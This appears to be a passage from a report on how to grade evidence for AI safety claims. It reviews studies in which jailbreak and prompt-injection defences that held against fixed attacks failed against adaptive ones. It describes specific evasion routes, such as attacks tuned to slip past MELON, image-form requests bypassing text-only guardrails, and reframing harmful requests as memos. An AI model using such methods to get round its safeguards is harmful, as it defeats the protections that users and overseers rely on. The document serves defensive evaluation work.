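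They used two methods to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case, which argued that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. The first method assumes the components are independent and multiplies the confidence in each, so 95% confidence in the whole requires 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%, in every component. The second method adds up the doubts. Seven equal doubts may total no more than 5%, which allows about 0.7% for each and gives nearly the same answer. If confidence in each component were 95% instead, confidence in the whole would be about 70% by multiplication and 65% by adding doubts.

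A full safety case has many more than seven components, so by this calculation high confidence seems unattainable. Barrett and colleagues note that other structures might allow more confidence, especially if several different arguments support the same claim. If two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that both were unsound would be 4%. In practice the two would probably share assumptions, such as that the testers were about as skilled as real attackers, so the chance that both were unsound would be higher.

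Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the component probabilities with a variation on the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Their variation uses language models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong, since a panel of similar models could repeat the same mistake every time.

An outside review of a real safety case had mixed results with a less ambitious method. Google DeepMind had argued that its models were incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose a model fails every test of stealth. A model incapable of stealth would certainly fail them all, but a capable model might also have a 50% chance of doing so,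 because the tests differ from real work. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was incapable should then raise that estimate to only about 67%. If a capable model had only a 10% chance of failing them all, the same result would justify raising the estimate to about 91%.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the two reviewers who tried estimating probabilities found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing. The review found moderate support for a narrow claim about the specific behaviours tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recounts that support was weak for the stronger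 claims about abilities that would matter in deployment. This ranking of the claims seems more trustworthy than any percentage, and a scale with a few grades can express it.

### Grades for AI systems and companies

Some published grades measure how well a system or a company did, though they look like grades of evidence. The industry consortium MLCommons grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. For the consortium's jailbreak benchmark, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested each system on hazardous prompts, first as written and then altered with publicly known jailbreak techniques. The resilience gap is the resulting fall in the share of acceptable responses. Across 39 text systems, that share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. Thirty-five systems got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades.

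MLCommons grades a system by its share of unsafe responses. Excellent requires at most 0.1%. The other four grades compare the system with a reference system. For example, Good means between half and one and a half times the reference's rate, and Poor means at least three times. A grade can therefore change when MLCommons picks a new reference, even if the graded system stays the same.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge that labelled the responses was poor. On a sample of 921 items altered with the attack techniques, it passed 17.1% of the unsafe responses and flagged 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, a system that never gave an unsafe response under attack would still appear to do so 29.7% of the time and could not come near a grade of Excellent. The average reported rate of 39.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 19%. On the unaltered prompts, the judge flagged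 only 20.1% of all responses, so it must make fewer false alarms there. Some of the resilience gap could therefore come from the judge doing worse on altered prompts. Goel and colleagues rely on the comparison with a reference system to cancel out much of this error, and they present the benchmark as a draft.

MLCommons also warns that its grades don't assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. The grades also depend heavily on the choice of techniques, since a few of them did much of the damage and the weak ones diluted the average. Auto Mode's zero in 720 would earn Excellent on the same bands, although it is very weak evidence that the classifier does anything for those models. The MLCommons grade describes the result, and the evidence for that result still needs a separate grade.

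A safety claim should need stronger evidence when a failure would be worse. *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?* (Whitmer, McAlister and Huberty, 2026) proposes such a standard for AI mental health tools. It sorts failures into four severity categories, from cold or insufficient responses to knowingly enabling harm, and matches these with four types of evidence, from internal testing to real-world deployment. A vendor would have to state which category its claim covers and supply evidence suited to that category.

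Whitmer and colleagues criticize the single score that vendors advertise as proof of safety. Like an overall refusal rate, such a score can hide the worst failures. Their proposal is difficult to carry out because evidence from real use comes from real people, and nobody should wait for harm to collect evidence of the worst failures. They suggest gathering evidence in sequence so that at-risk users don't use an untested system. Their proposed standard is under review, but the principle applies well beyond mental health.

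Rubrics for company safety frameworks grade the policies in which AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, rather than the evidence for a particular claim. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, with results ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They assessed whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and they caution that companies may not do what their documents promise. Anthropic's 34% is no reason to believe or doubt its figures for Auto Mode, because the quality of a company's policy doesn't determine how well its claims are supported.

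### The working scale

The five-step scale used to grade Claims 1 and 2 combines these ideas. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether two graders would give the same claim the same grade. Like GRADE, it applies to one claim at a time and doesn't cover the decision about release. Its middle steps, like the Common Criteria, measure how hard testers tried to break the specific product. Like AgentStripes, it ranks documents lowest and independent testing highest.

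The table gives the minimum evidence for each grade. The first three sample claims concern real products, and the last two are invented.

| Grade | Minimum evidence | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative | None beyond somebody's opinion, or evidence that concerns a different claim | An expert with two weeks would not find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. |
| Argued | Reasons that would make the claim likely, with assumptions that others can check, but no test of the claim itself | Restricting Claude Code's network access limits the harm from an attack that Auto Mode misses. |
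| Measured on known attacks | A test of the named version with attacks fixed in advance, reporting the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and the rule for counting success | None of 720 attempts from 72 fixed scenarios succeeded against each of three Claude models in Auto Mode. |
| Measured under held-out adaptive attack | The same details, from attackers who revised their attacks against the named version, using attacks the developer had not seen or trained on, with their skill, access and effort stated | Five experts with 40 hours each found no universal jailbreak for biology in the June version of a chatbot. |
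| Independently confirmed | Everything required for the previous grade, plus a compatible result from a second team that doesn't depend on the developer and designs its own attacks | A university team then spent 200 hours on its own attacks against the June version and found none either. |

Despite its name, the "known attacks" grade covers any attacks fixed in advance, even ones that are new to the developer. It therefore includes both Trajectory Labs' scenarios and Apollo's held-out attacks on the strengthened classifier.

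A claim that a system is vulnerable can earn a high grade. Rehberger's attack was both held out and adaptive, so the claim that an expert can hijack Claude Code in this way is measured under held-out adaptive attack. Such a claim is much easier to establish than a safety claim, because a few successes are enough to show that an attack exists, but a better attacker might still succeed where a few attempts have failed.

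A possible objection to the scale is that it combines two different questions, how the testers attacked and who they were, into a single order. It ranks a developer's own adaptive test above an outsider's test with fixed attacks, even though the developer has more reason to want a good result. This order is based on a judgement that defences fail more often because attackers adapt than because developers misreport their tests. Someone who distrusts a developer may reasonably disagree, so every grade should appear with the name of whoever ran the test. AI Assurance Levels, a separate proposal for outside audits, grade the auditors' access and scrutiny directly.

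The grade also doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so that number has to be reported beside it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that some failure rates are too low to certify with any benchmark of feasible size, and that developers should report every result with the claim it supports.

In AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues had language models rate 30 public agent projects, then repeated the ratings. When the models saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 projects got the same outcome, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. If human graders behave similarly, two people who read the same documents will usually agree, and many disputes over a grade will arise because people read different documents. A grader should therefore list the evidence along with the grade.

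Some safety claims are about ordinary use, where no one is attacking the system. A developer may claim that its coding agent rarely deletes the wrong files, or that a mental health tool directs people in crisis to human help. These users want the system to work, so an attack designed to break it would not test the claim. Testers instead use held-out cases, which are new cases drawn from the conditions the claim describes. The two middle grades become "measured on known cases" and "measured on held-out cases", and the top grade requires a second team to test the system with its own cases.

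To decide which version applies, a grader can ask whether anyone would gain by making the claim false. The answer can differ between users. For example, the claim that a chatbot never gives out methods of self-harm covers both people who ask directly and people who disguise the request to get past the safeguards. The developer should split it into two claims, one for each group, test the first on held-out conversations and the second with adaptive attacks, and grade them separately.

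## How safety claims have fared when attackers adapted

The working scale ranks adaptive tests above fixed ones because many defences did well against fixed attacks and then failed against attacks designed to break them. Researchers first documented this pattern in image classifiers, several years before chatbots became popular.

### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many defences and reported good results against the attacks that existed then. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published methods for detecting altered pictures and got past all of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and broke six completely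 and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen newer defences.

The 2018 paper explains how weak defences had passed their tests. Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows which small changes to a picture would do most to fool the classifier. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless without eliminating the pictures that fooled the classifier. Standard attacks failed, so these defences looked strong until Athalye and his co-authors found ways around this. One approach that did hold up was to generate fresh attacks throughout training, which gave the classifier real resistance, at least to the kinds of attack it had trained on.

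The 2020 paper is more troubling for a grader, because the developers of those thirteen defences had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, but the attacks were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the defence. So a developer can honestly call a test adaptive and still miss an attack that an outsider finds.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) did the same for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

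They picked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. Three defences add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter what goes in or comes out, and two set a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb. The team had four classes of attack:

- **Gradient-based attacks**, adapted from the work on images.
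- **Reinforcement learning**, which trains a language model to write better attacks by scoring its attempts.
- **Search**, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts.
- **Human attackers**, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The organisers did not tell them which defences were in place.

The team chose whichever automated attack seemed most likely to work against each defence, and added the human contest for some.

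The table covers the eight defences tested in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles email, travel and similar tasks while reading content that may contain injected instructions. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack is the automated search, which could query the system up to 800 times in each scenario. All rows are for Gemini 2.5 Pro except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

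| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the input with special symbols | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
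| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported the 2% figure, but Nasr and colleagues got 5% when they ran the fixed attack themselves. The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack beat RPO, an automatically optimised protective prompt, 98% of the time, and beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training, every time. It also defeated Data Sentinel, although its developers had reported that it caught almost all attacks, including some adaptive ones.

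On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting had lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% (the first row) to 28%, so it gave little protection even against that attack. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so a score of zero with a defence added was no evidence that the defence worked, much as in the commissioned test of Auto Mode. The search succeeded 75% of the time against undefended GPT-5 Mini, and between 47% and 81% of the time with the defences.

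PIGuard's 71% was the best result in the table, but PIGuard also blocked a lot of legitimate work, and a filter that does that will stop some attacks incidentally. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard.

Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from an injected instruction. A search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With the published paper and code, the attacker found instructions that took effect only in the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

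People did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because up to 500 people worked on each scenario and the search tried each one only once. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any of the six models in the contest. A developer could truthfully publish that 2.4%, and customers would not learn from it that attackers eventually succeeded.

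### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini

Most of those twelve defences were additions to a model. Two earlier studies tested models that developers had themselves made more resistant to attack.

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models in AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the institute and UK AISI then developed new attacks against this model using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace. On the tasks they had held out, their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so they did not depend on a quirk of the workplace.

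CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the second figure would be close to 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini with adaptive attacks and published the results, including the bad ones. The company trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0 (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In a test of 1,799 prompts containing old attacks, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best one extracted a user's passport number in 94.6% of trials involving a calendar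 tool, which Google DeepMind had left out of the training, and in 53.6% of trials involving an email tool, which it had included. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The training did help. With new attacks against each model, the average success rate across three attack methods and both tools fell from about 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. The old attacks correctly showed that Gemini 2.5 was better than its predecessor, but they made the remaining risk look much smaller than it was.

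Shi and colleagues also tested eight separate defences for Gemini 2.0, on the calendar task only. The table compares the best of three attacks when optimised against the undefended model and when optimised with the defence in place.

| Defence added to Gemini 2.0 | Best attack optimised without the defence | Best attack optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
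| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Asking the model whether it is under attack | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Filter for improbable strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Classifier that compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

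Two of the defences did better against the adaptive attacks than against existing ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the optimiser poor feedback, so it got stuck while successful attacks still existed. Athalye and his co-authors had found the same problem in image classifiers. In the sixth row, a tester who ran only the adaptive attacks would have reported a 14.8% success rate, although existing attacks worked 68.2% of the time. The higher figure is the better guide to what an attacker could do.

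The last two defences held up against every attack in the study. The warning would be awkward in a real product because it tells the model not to reveal private information, which users sometimes want it to send to people they trust. Still, the warning and Gemini 2.5's training together reduced the best attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, so an adaptive test can also produce results that favour the developer.

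### Separating adaptation from extra attempts

Adaptive attackers usually make more attempts than a fixed test does, and more attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing from them. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separate the two effects. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees how its earlier attempts went, while the defender starts each round with no memory of them. Three leading models took turns as attacker and defender, for 945 contests in all. Depending on the defender, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests in the first round and in 7.9% to 16.8% by the fifteenth. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, gives slightly higher figures.)

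In a further experiment on three scenarios, all the attackers had 15 attempts, but only some could see what had happened in earlier attempts. Attackers with this information succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none of 36. In these scenarios, attackers succeeded because they could learn from failure, but three scenarios are too few to show how large the effect is in general.

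Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attacks. These worked again 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two. This poor transfer helps explain why a new model looks safe when tested against a library of old attacks. Transfer between two models also depended on the direction. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

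In one result that favours the defenders, the attackers' success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model had access to the earlier rounds. It was 14.8% when the attacker had instructions written for such a defender. Real attackers can often avoid this defence by opening a new session, but a product that tracks suspicious users across sessions might do better than these tests suggest.

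### When the developer's own adaptive test falls short

JBShield, a jailbreak detector, is a recent example of the problem seen in the thirteen image defences. It checks a model's internals for two signals, one associated with harmful content and the other with jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its developers tested it with an adaptive attack and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

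In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried several attacks on the JBShield defence. The first aimed only to stop the model from refusing, and it succeeded 6.1% of the time. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that JBShield was robust. The second targeted the detector and succeeded 50.0% of the time. The third combined both aims and succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector alone. Against the full defence, which also steers the model back towards refusing, it succeeded 30.7% of the time.

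These percentages leave out prompts for which the search produced no candidate attack. If those prompts count as failed attacks, the second and third attacks each succeeded on 47 of 100 prompts, so by that measure the last refinement did not raise the success rate. Under either count, the success rate is far above 0%.

Derya and Sunar then built their own detector and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took about thirteen times as many steps as their attack on JBShield. That is a good result, but they were testing their own detector, as JBShield's developers were when they reported 0%. The new detector also caught only 58% of prompts from one existing jailbreak method, so an attacker might not need a new method to get past it.

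### Models that did better under multi-turn attack

In May 2026 Cisco, which sells AI security products, published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), the broadest comparison of commercial models in this group of studies. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt during the conversation. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of multi-turn attacks. The rates were 2.19% and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

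Three Amazon models failed less often under multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of single prompts and 7.89% of multi-turn attacks, the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models. Nova Lite and Nova Micro each fell from about 64% or 65% to around 30%. One possible reason is that Cisco had chosen the single prompts partly for their high success rates. The multi-turn attacks may also have worked better against some models than others. Conley and Chang present the study only as a comparison and don't establish a cause.

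Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, and it tested them without the filters that products usually add. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Amy Chang said that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". The study didn't measure this, though it may be true. The Amazon results suggest that Cisco didn't report only what suited its argument. They are also the clearest evidence here that a model's single-turn score doesn't predict its multi-turn score, or even whether it will be higher or lower.

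### How far the record generalises

Someone defending a fixed test could object, with some justification, that researchers chose these defences because they expected to break them. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and researchers seldom publish failed attempts to break a defence. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences such as CaMeL, which settle the agent's sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted content, because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means that the record mostly covers safeguards that depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack, and provides little evidence about safeguards that restrict what the agent can do.

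Many of the twelve defenses were also academic prototypes, which a company with a security team might improve on, but Model Armor is a Google product, and developers can install PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector. None of the twelve had the layers of protection around a major chatbot, or anything like Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against universal jailbreaks. Evidence from commercial models is less one-sided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

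With so many attempts, the fact that every model failed at least once means very little. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 21,000, and a model that failed once in a thousand attempts would still have failed about 21 times. The seventeenfold difference in rates is more useful to someone choosing a model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes the same point about the contest and adds that more capable models were not always more secure.

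Successful attacks usually needed few queries, which weakens the objection that the attackers had unrealistic budgets. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Their search could make 800 queries, but where it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 at less than $10. The attackers' access was more generous than their budgets. In the tests of filters, for example, the search could see the filter's confidence score, which a commercial product would normally hide, and no one was banning accounts.

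### Why the discount is not a probability

All twelve defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues failed. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short run of results, would give the next defence a 13 in 14 chance of failing, or about 93%. The calculation assumes that the next defence comes from the same population as the first twelve, and nobody can say what that population is. It also requires a single definition of failure. The study's attacks succeeded at a rate of 71% against PIGuard and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and both count as failures here. Some of the twelve might have passed if the attacker had a budget of five queries instead of 800.

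A grader can't reliably estimate the success rate of adaptive attacks by multiplying the reported rate by a fixed number, such as turning 1% into 10%, because the ratio varies too much between models. The adaptive success rate was 48 times the fixed one for MetaSecAlign and nine times for GPT-5.4 in Cisco's test, but for Nova 2 Lite the multi-turn rate was about a quarter of the single-turn rate.

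The record supports treating the success rate under adaptive attack as unknown until someone measures it. A result from fixed attacks keeps its grade as a claim about those attacks, but even a rate near zero should add very little confidence to a claim about attackers who adapt. This is a large discount, because most readers of "0% of attacks succeeded" will assume that the rate for a determined attacker is at least fairly low. Under adaptive attack, MetaSecAlign, which started at 2%, offered no meaningful protection, and neither did StruQ's training, while the rate for the last classifier in Google DeepMind's table rose only from 0.4% to 3.0%. Readers could not have predicted this difference from the low starting figures.

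Fixed tests are better at comparing defences than at estimating the remaining risk. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defences that did best against AgentDojo's template, PIGuard and MELON, also did best against the search, and the old attacks on Gemini correctly showed that version 2.5 had improved. Such comparisons work only if the fixed attacks sometimes succeed. On GPT-5 Mini, the template scored zero against every defence, so it could not distinguish a defence that later failed 47% of the time from one that failed 81%.

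The discount should be smaller for a safeguard that limits what an agent can do, because an attacker has to break the restriction itself, not just persuade a model. But until someone tests the restriction, the claim that it holds rests only on argument.

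## Designing a test with held-out adaptive attacks

To replace such an argument with a measurement, a test needs attacks that are both held out and adaptive, because the two properties expose different failures. Held-out attacks test whether a defence generalises beyond the examples its developers had, since a filter trained on a thousand role-play jailbreaks may have learned only to recognise role-play. Attacks also need to be adaptive to show whether a developer has fixed a weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it. For example, if a developer blocks harmful requests framed as fiction, a fixed set of fictional requests will fail from then on, and only an attacker who looks for a way round the block will find that the same requests still work when framed as office memos.

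The table follows the order in which testers must make their choices. A careful reader can find signs of most mistakes in the results.

| Step | What the testers decide | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the system | Which model, safeguards, settings and instructions count as the system | The same attacks get different results at the start and end of the test |
| 2. Divide the attacks | Which families of attack the defence team may study | The defence stops the held-out attacks but not newly written ones |
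| 3. Describe the attacker | What the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker controls | The defence gives one verdict on every input, or uses information it would lack in a real product |
| 4. Fix the rules | Attempts, hours, stopping point and what counts as success | Attackers were still finding new successes when their time ran out |
| 5. Run the comparisons | The undefended system, a positive control and harmless requests | The attacks fail even without the defence |
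| 6. Attack | Which people and which automated methods take part | People quickly succeed where the automated attacks failed |
| 7. Check the grader | Who reviews the automated verdicts | Reviewers reject many of the reported successes |
| 8. Fix and attack again | Which families are still unseen | The old attacks fail but fresh ones work as often as before |

### Freezing the system

A result applies only to the system the attackers faced, so testers first freeze that system and record what it contains. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, calls for evaluations that lock the model version.

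The freeze has to include settings that look trivial. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested guardrail models, which label a request as safe or unsafe before the main model answers it. Changing only the instruction template around each request moved the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B between 48.6% and 69.3%, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B stayed within about one percentage point.

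Results can also drift when nobody has knowingly changed anything. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how much guardrails contribute to the safety of the systems around them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, and their results varied by up to 10 points between rounds of data collection. They therefore repeated some comparisons, running both arms in the same round. Rerunning a few of the first day's attacks on the last day is a precaution that takes less work.

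If testers find a flaw so serious that the developer wants to fix it at once, the developer should fix it. That ends the test of the frozen version, and the fixed version needs its own test.

### Dividing attacks by family

A family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness, such as requests framed as professional research or requests hidden in a code. Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts built from ten templates and holds out 200 at random. The defence team will almost certainly have seen every template, so the held-out prompts test little more than whether the defence recognises those templates. Holding out all the prompts from two templates is better, and holding out two whole techniques is better still.

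The testers have to judge where one attack family ends and another begins, and they should write down that judgement before they see any results. The attackers start with the basic idea of a held-out family, try it on the frozen system and revise it, so the prompts that finally succeed may not exist when the test begins.

Young's study shows that guardrails can be much less accurate on unfamiliar attacks. It tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but was right on only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 percentage points.

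These figures need a correction because the two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts. By Young's published totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that passed nearly everything would score much better on the public set. The last two columns of the table use the same totals to remove this effect. Results for the new prompts are given as ranges because Young does not separately report the verdicts on the ten harmless ones.

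| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's fall is almost as large after the correction, but most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall disappears, because it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. A small gap between the sets doesn't make a guardrail good, since one that caught nothing would have no gap. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, but a buyer would do better to look at the share of new attacks a guardrail catches and its rate of false alarms. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught a larger share of new attacks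 than Qwen3Guard but wrongly blocked about a quarter of harmless requests.

Error rates also varied widely between families. On average, the guardrails misjudged 96.8% of the business-framed prompts, compared with 9% to 28% of prompts in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, depending on the category. But they also misjudged about 55% of the prompts in each of two older public collections of jailbreaks, so being public had not made those attacks easy to catch.

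Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to work, and tried each one once, without revising it. On the working scale, this is a measurement on known attacks. Some of the prompts may not count as harmful. One printed in the paper is only a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail might well be right to allow it.

### Keeping held-out attacks held out

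It is hard to prove that a defence was exposed to an attack before the test. Young suspects that some public prompts were in the guardrails' training data, but concedes that unfamiliar style or real differences in ability could also explain the gap.

Attacks can leak even if nobody publishes them. Testing a hosted model sends every prompt to the company that runs it, which may log the prompts and later train on them. A contractor may work for both the attackers and the defence team. Both teams may also use the same language model to generate attacks, which will make the held-out set resemble the training set even if nobody shared anything.

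The best protection against leakage is to test with attacks invented after the freeze, because they cannot have influenced the frozen version. For later versions, the testers need either a reserve of attacks that they have never sent to the developer's servers or an agreement about what happens to the logs. They can also write a few new attacks in each held-out family. If the defence does much worse on these than on the stored attacks, the stored ones may have leaked.

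The model under test shouldn't receive hints either. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, has one language model play the user and apply pressure. The companion gets its character description and the conversation, but not the category of harm being tested or the marking criteria.

### What the attacker knows and what the defence may read

Testers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but can't switch it off. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to agents that use tools. Its attacker knows the whole system's design, can write to at least one source that the agent reads and can keep revising the attack. The attacker can't alter the model's weights or the layer that enforces the rules.

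Giving attackers full knowledge of a defence is reasonable because its details tend not to stay secret. Developers describe their products in public, and attackers can learn a lot by probing. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan, who used clues such as response times and wording to tell whether a guardrail or the model itself had refused a request. Their method scored 0.98 on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. A result that depends on secrecy also becomes worthless once the design leaks. A developer who believes that secrecy helps can run the test with and without giving attackers this information, and publish both rates.

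The threat model also has to list every input the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues sent a model 100 plainly written harmful requests, first as text and then as pictures of the same text. WildGuard, which reads only text, blocked all 100 text requests but none of the picture versions, because it never received the pictures. It also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in picture form.

The harm from such a gap depends on the model behind the guardrail. The model in that test refused most of the requests by itself, so few attacks succeeded either way. A second model, Pixtral 12B, was more compliant. Picture attacks against it succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, about as often with either of two text-only guardrails, and 2% of the time with a guardrail that processes images.

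Testers can also give the defence too much information. Many attacks encode a harmful request so that it no longer looks harmful, and benchmarks often store both the encoded version and the original. If the test software passes the original to the guardrail, it receives text that no attacker would send. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded 1% of the time when WildGuard received the originals and 25% to 48% of the time when it received what the attacker had sent. Another defence, ECSO, seemed to reduce one attack's success rate by 63 percentage points, but without the extra information the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

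Zhang and colleagues then read the code of four other test programs and a popular benchmark. Some of the code made this mistake easy, but they found no other published result that the mistake had inflated. Testers can avoid the mistake by keeping the two versions in separate, clearly labelled fields and checking which one the defence reads.

### Fixing the budget, stopping point and success rule

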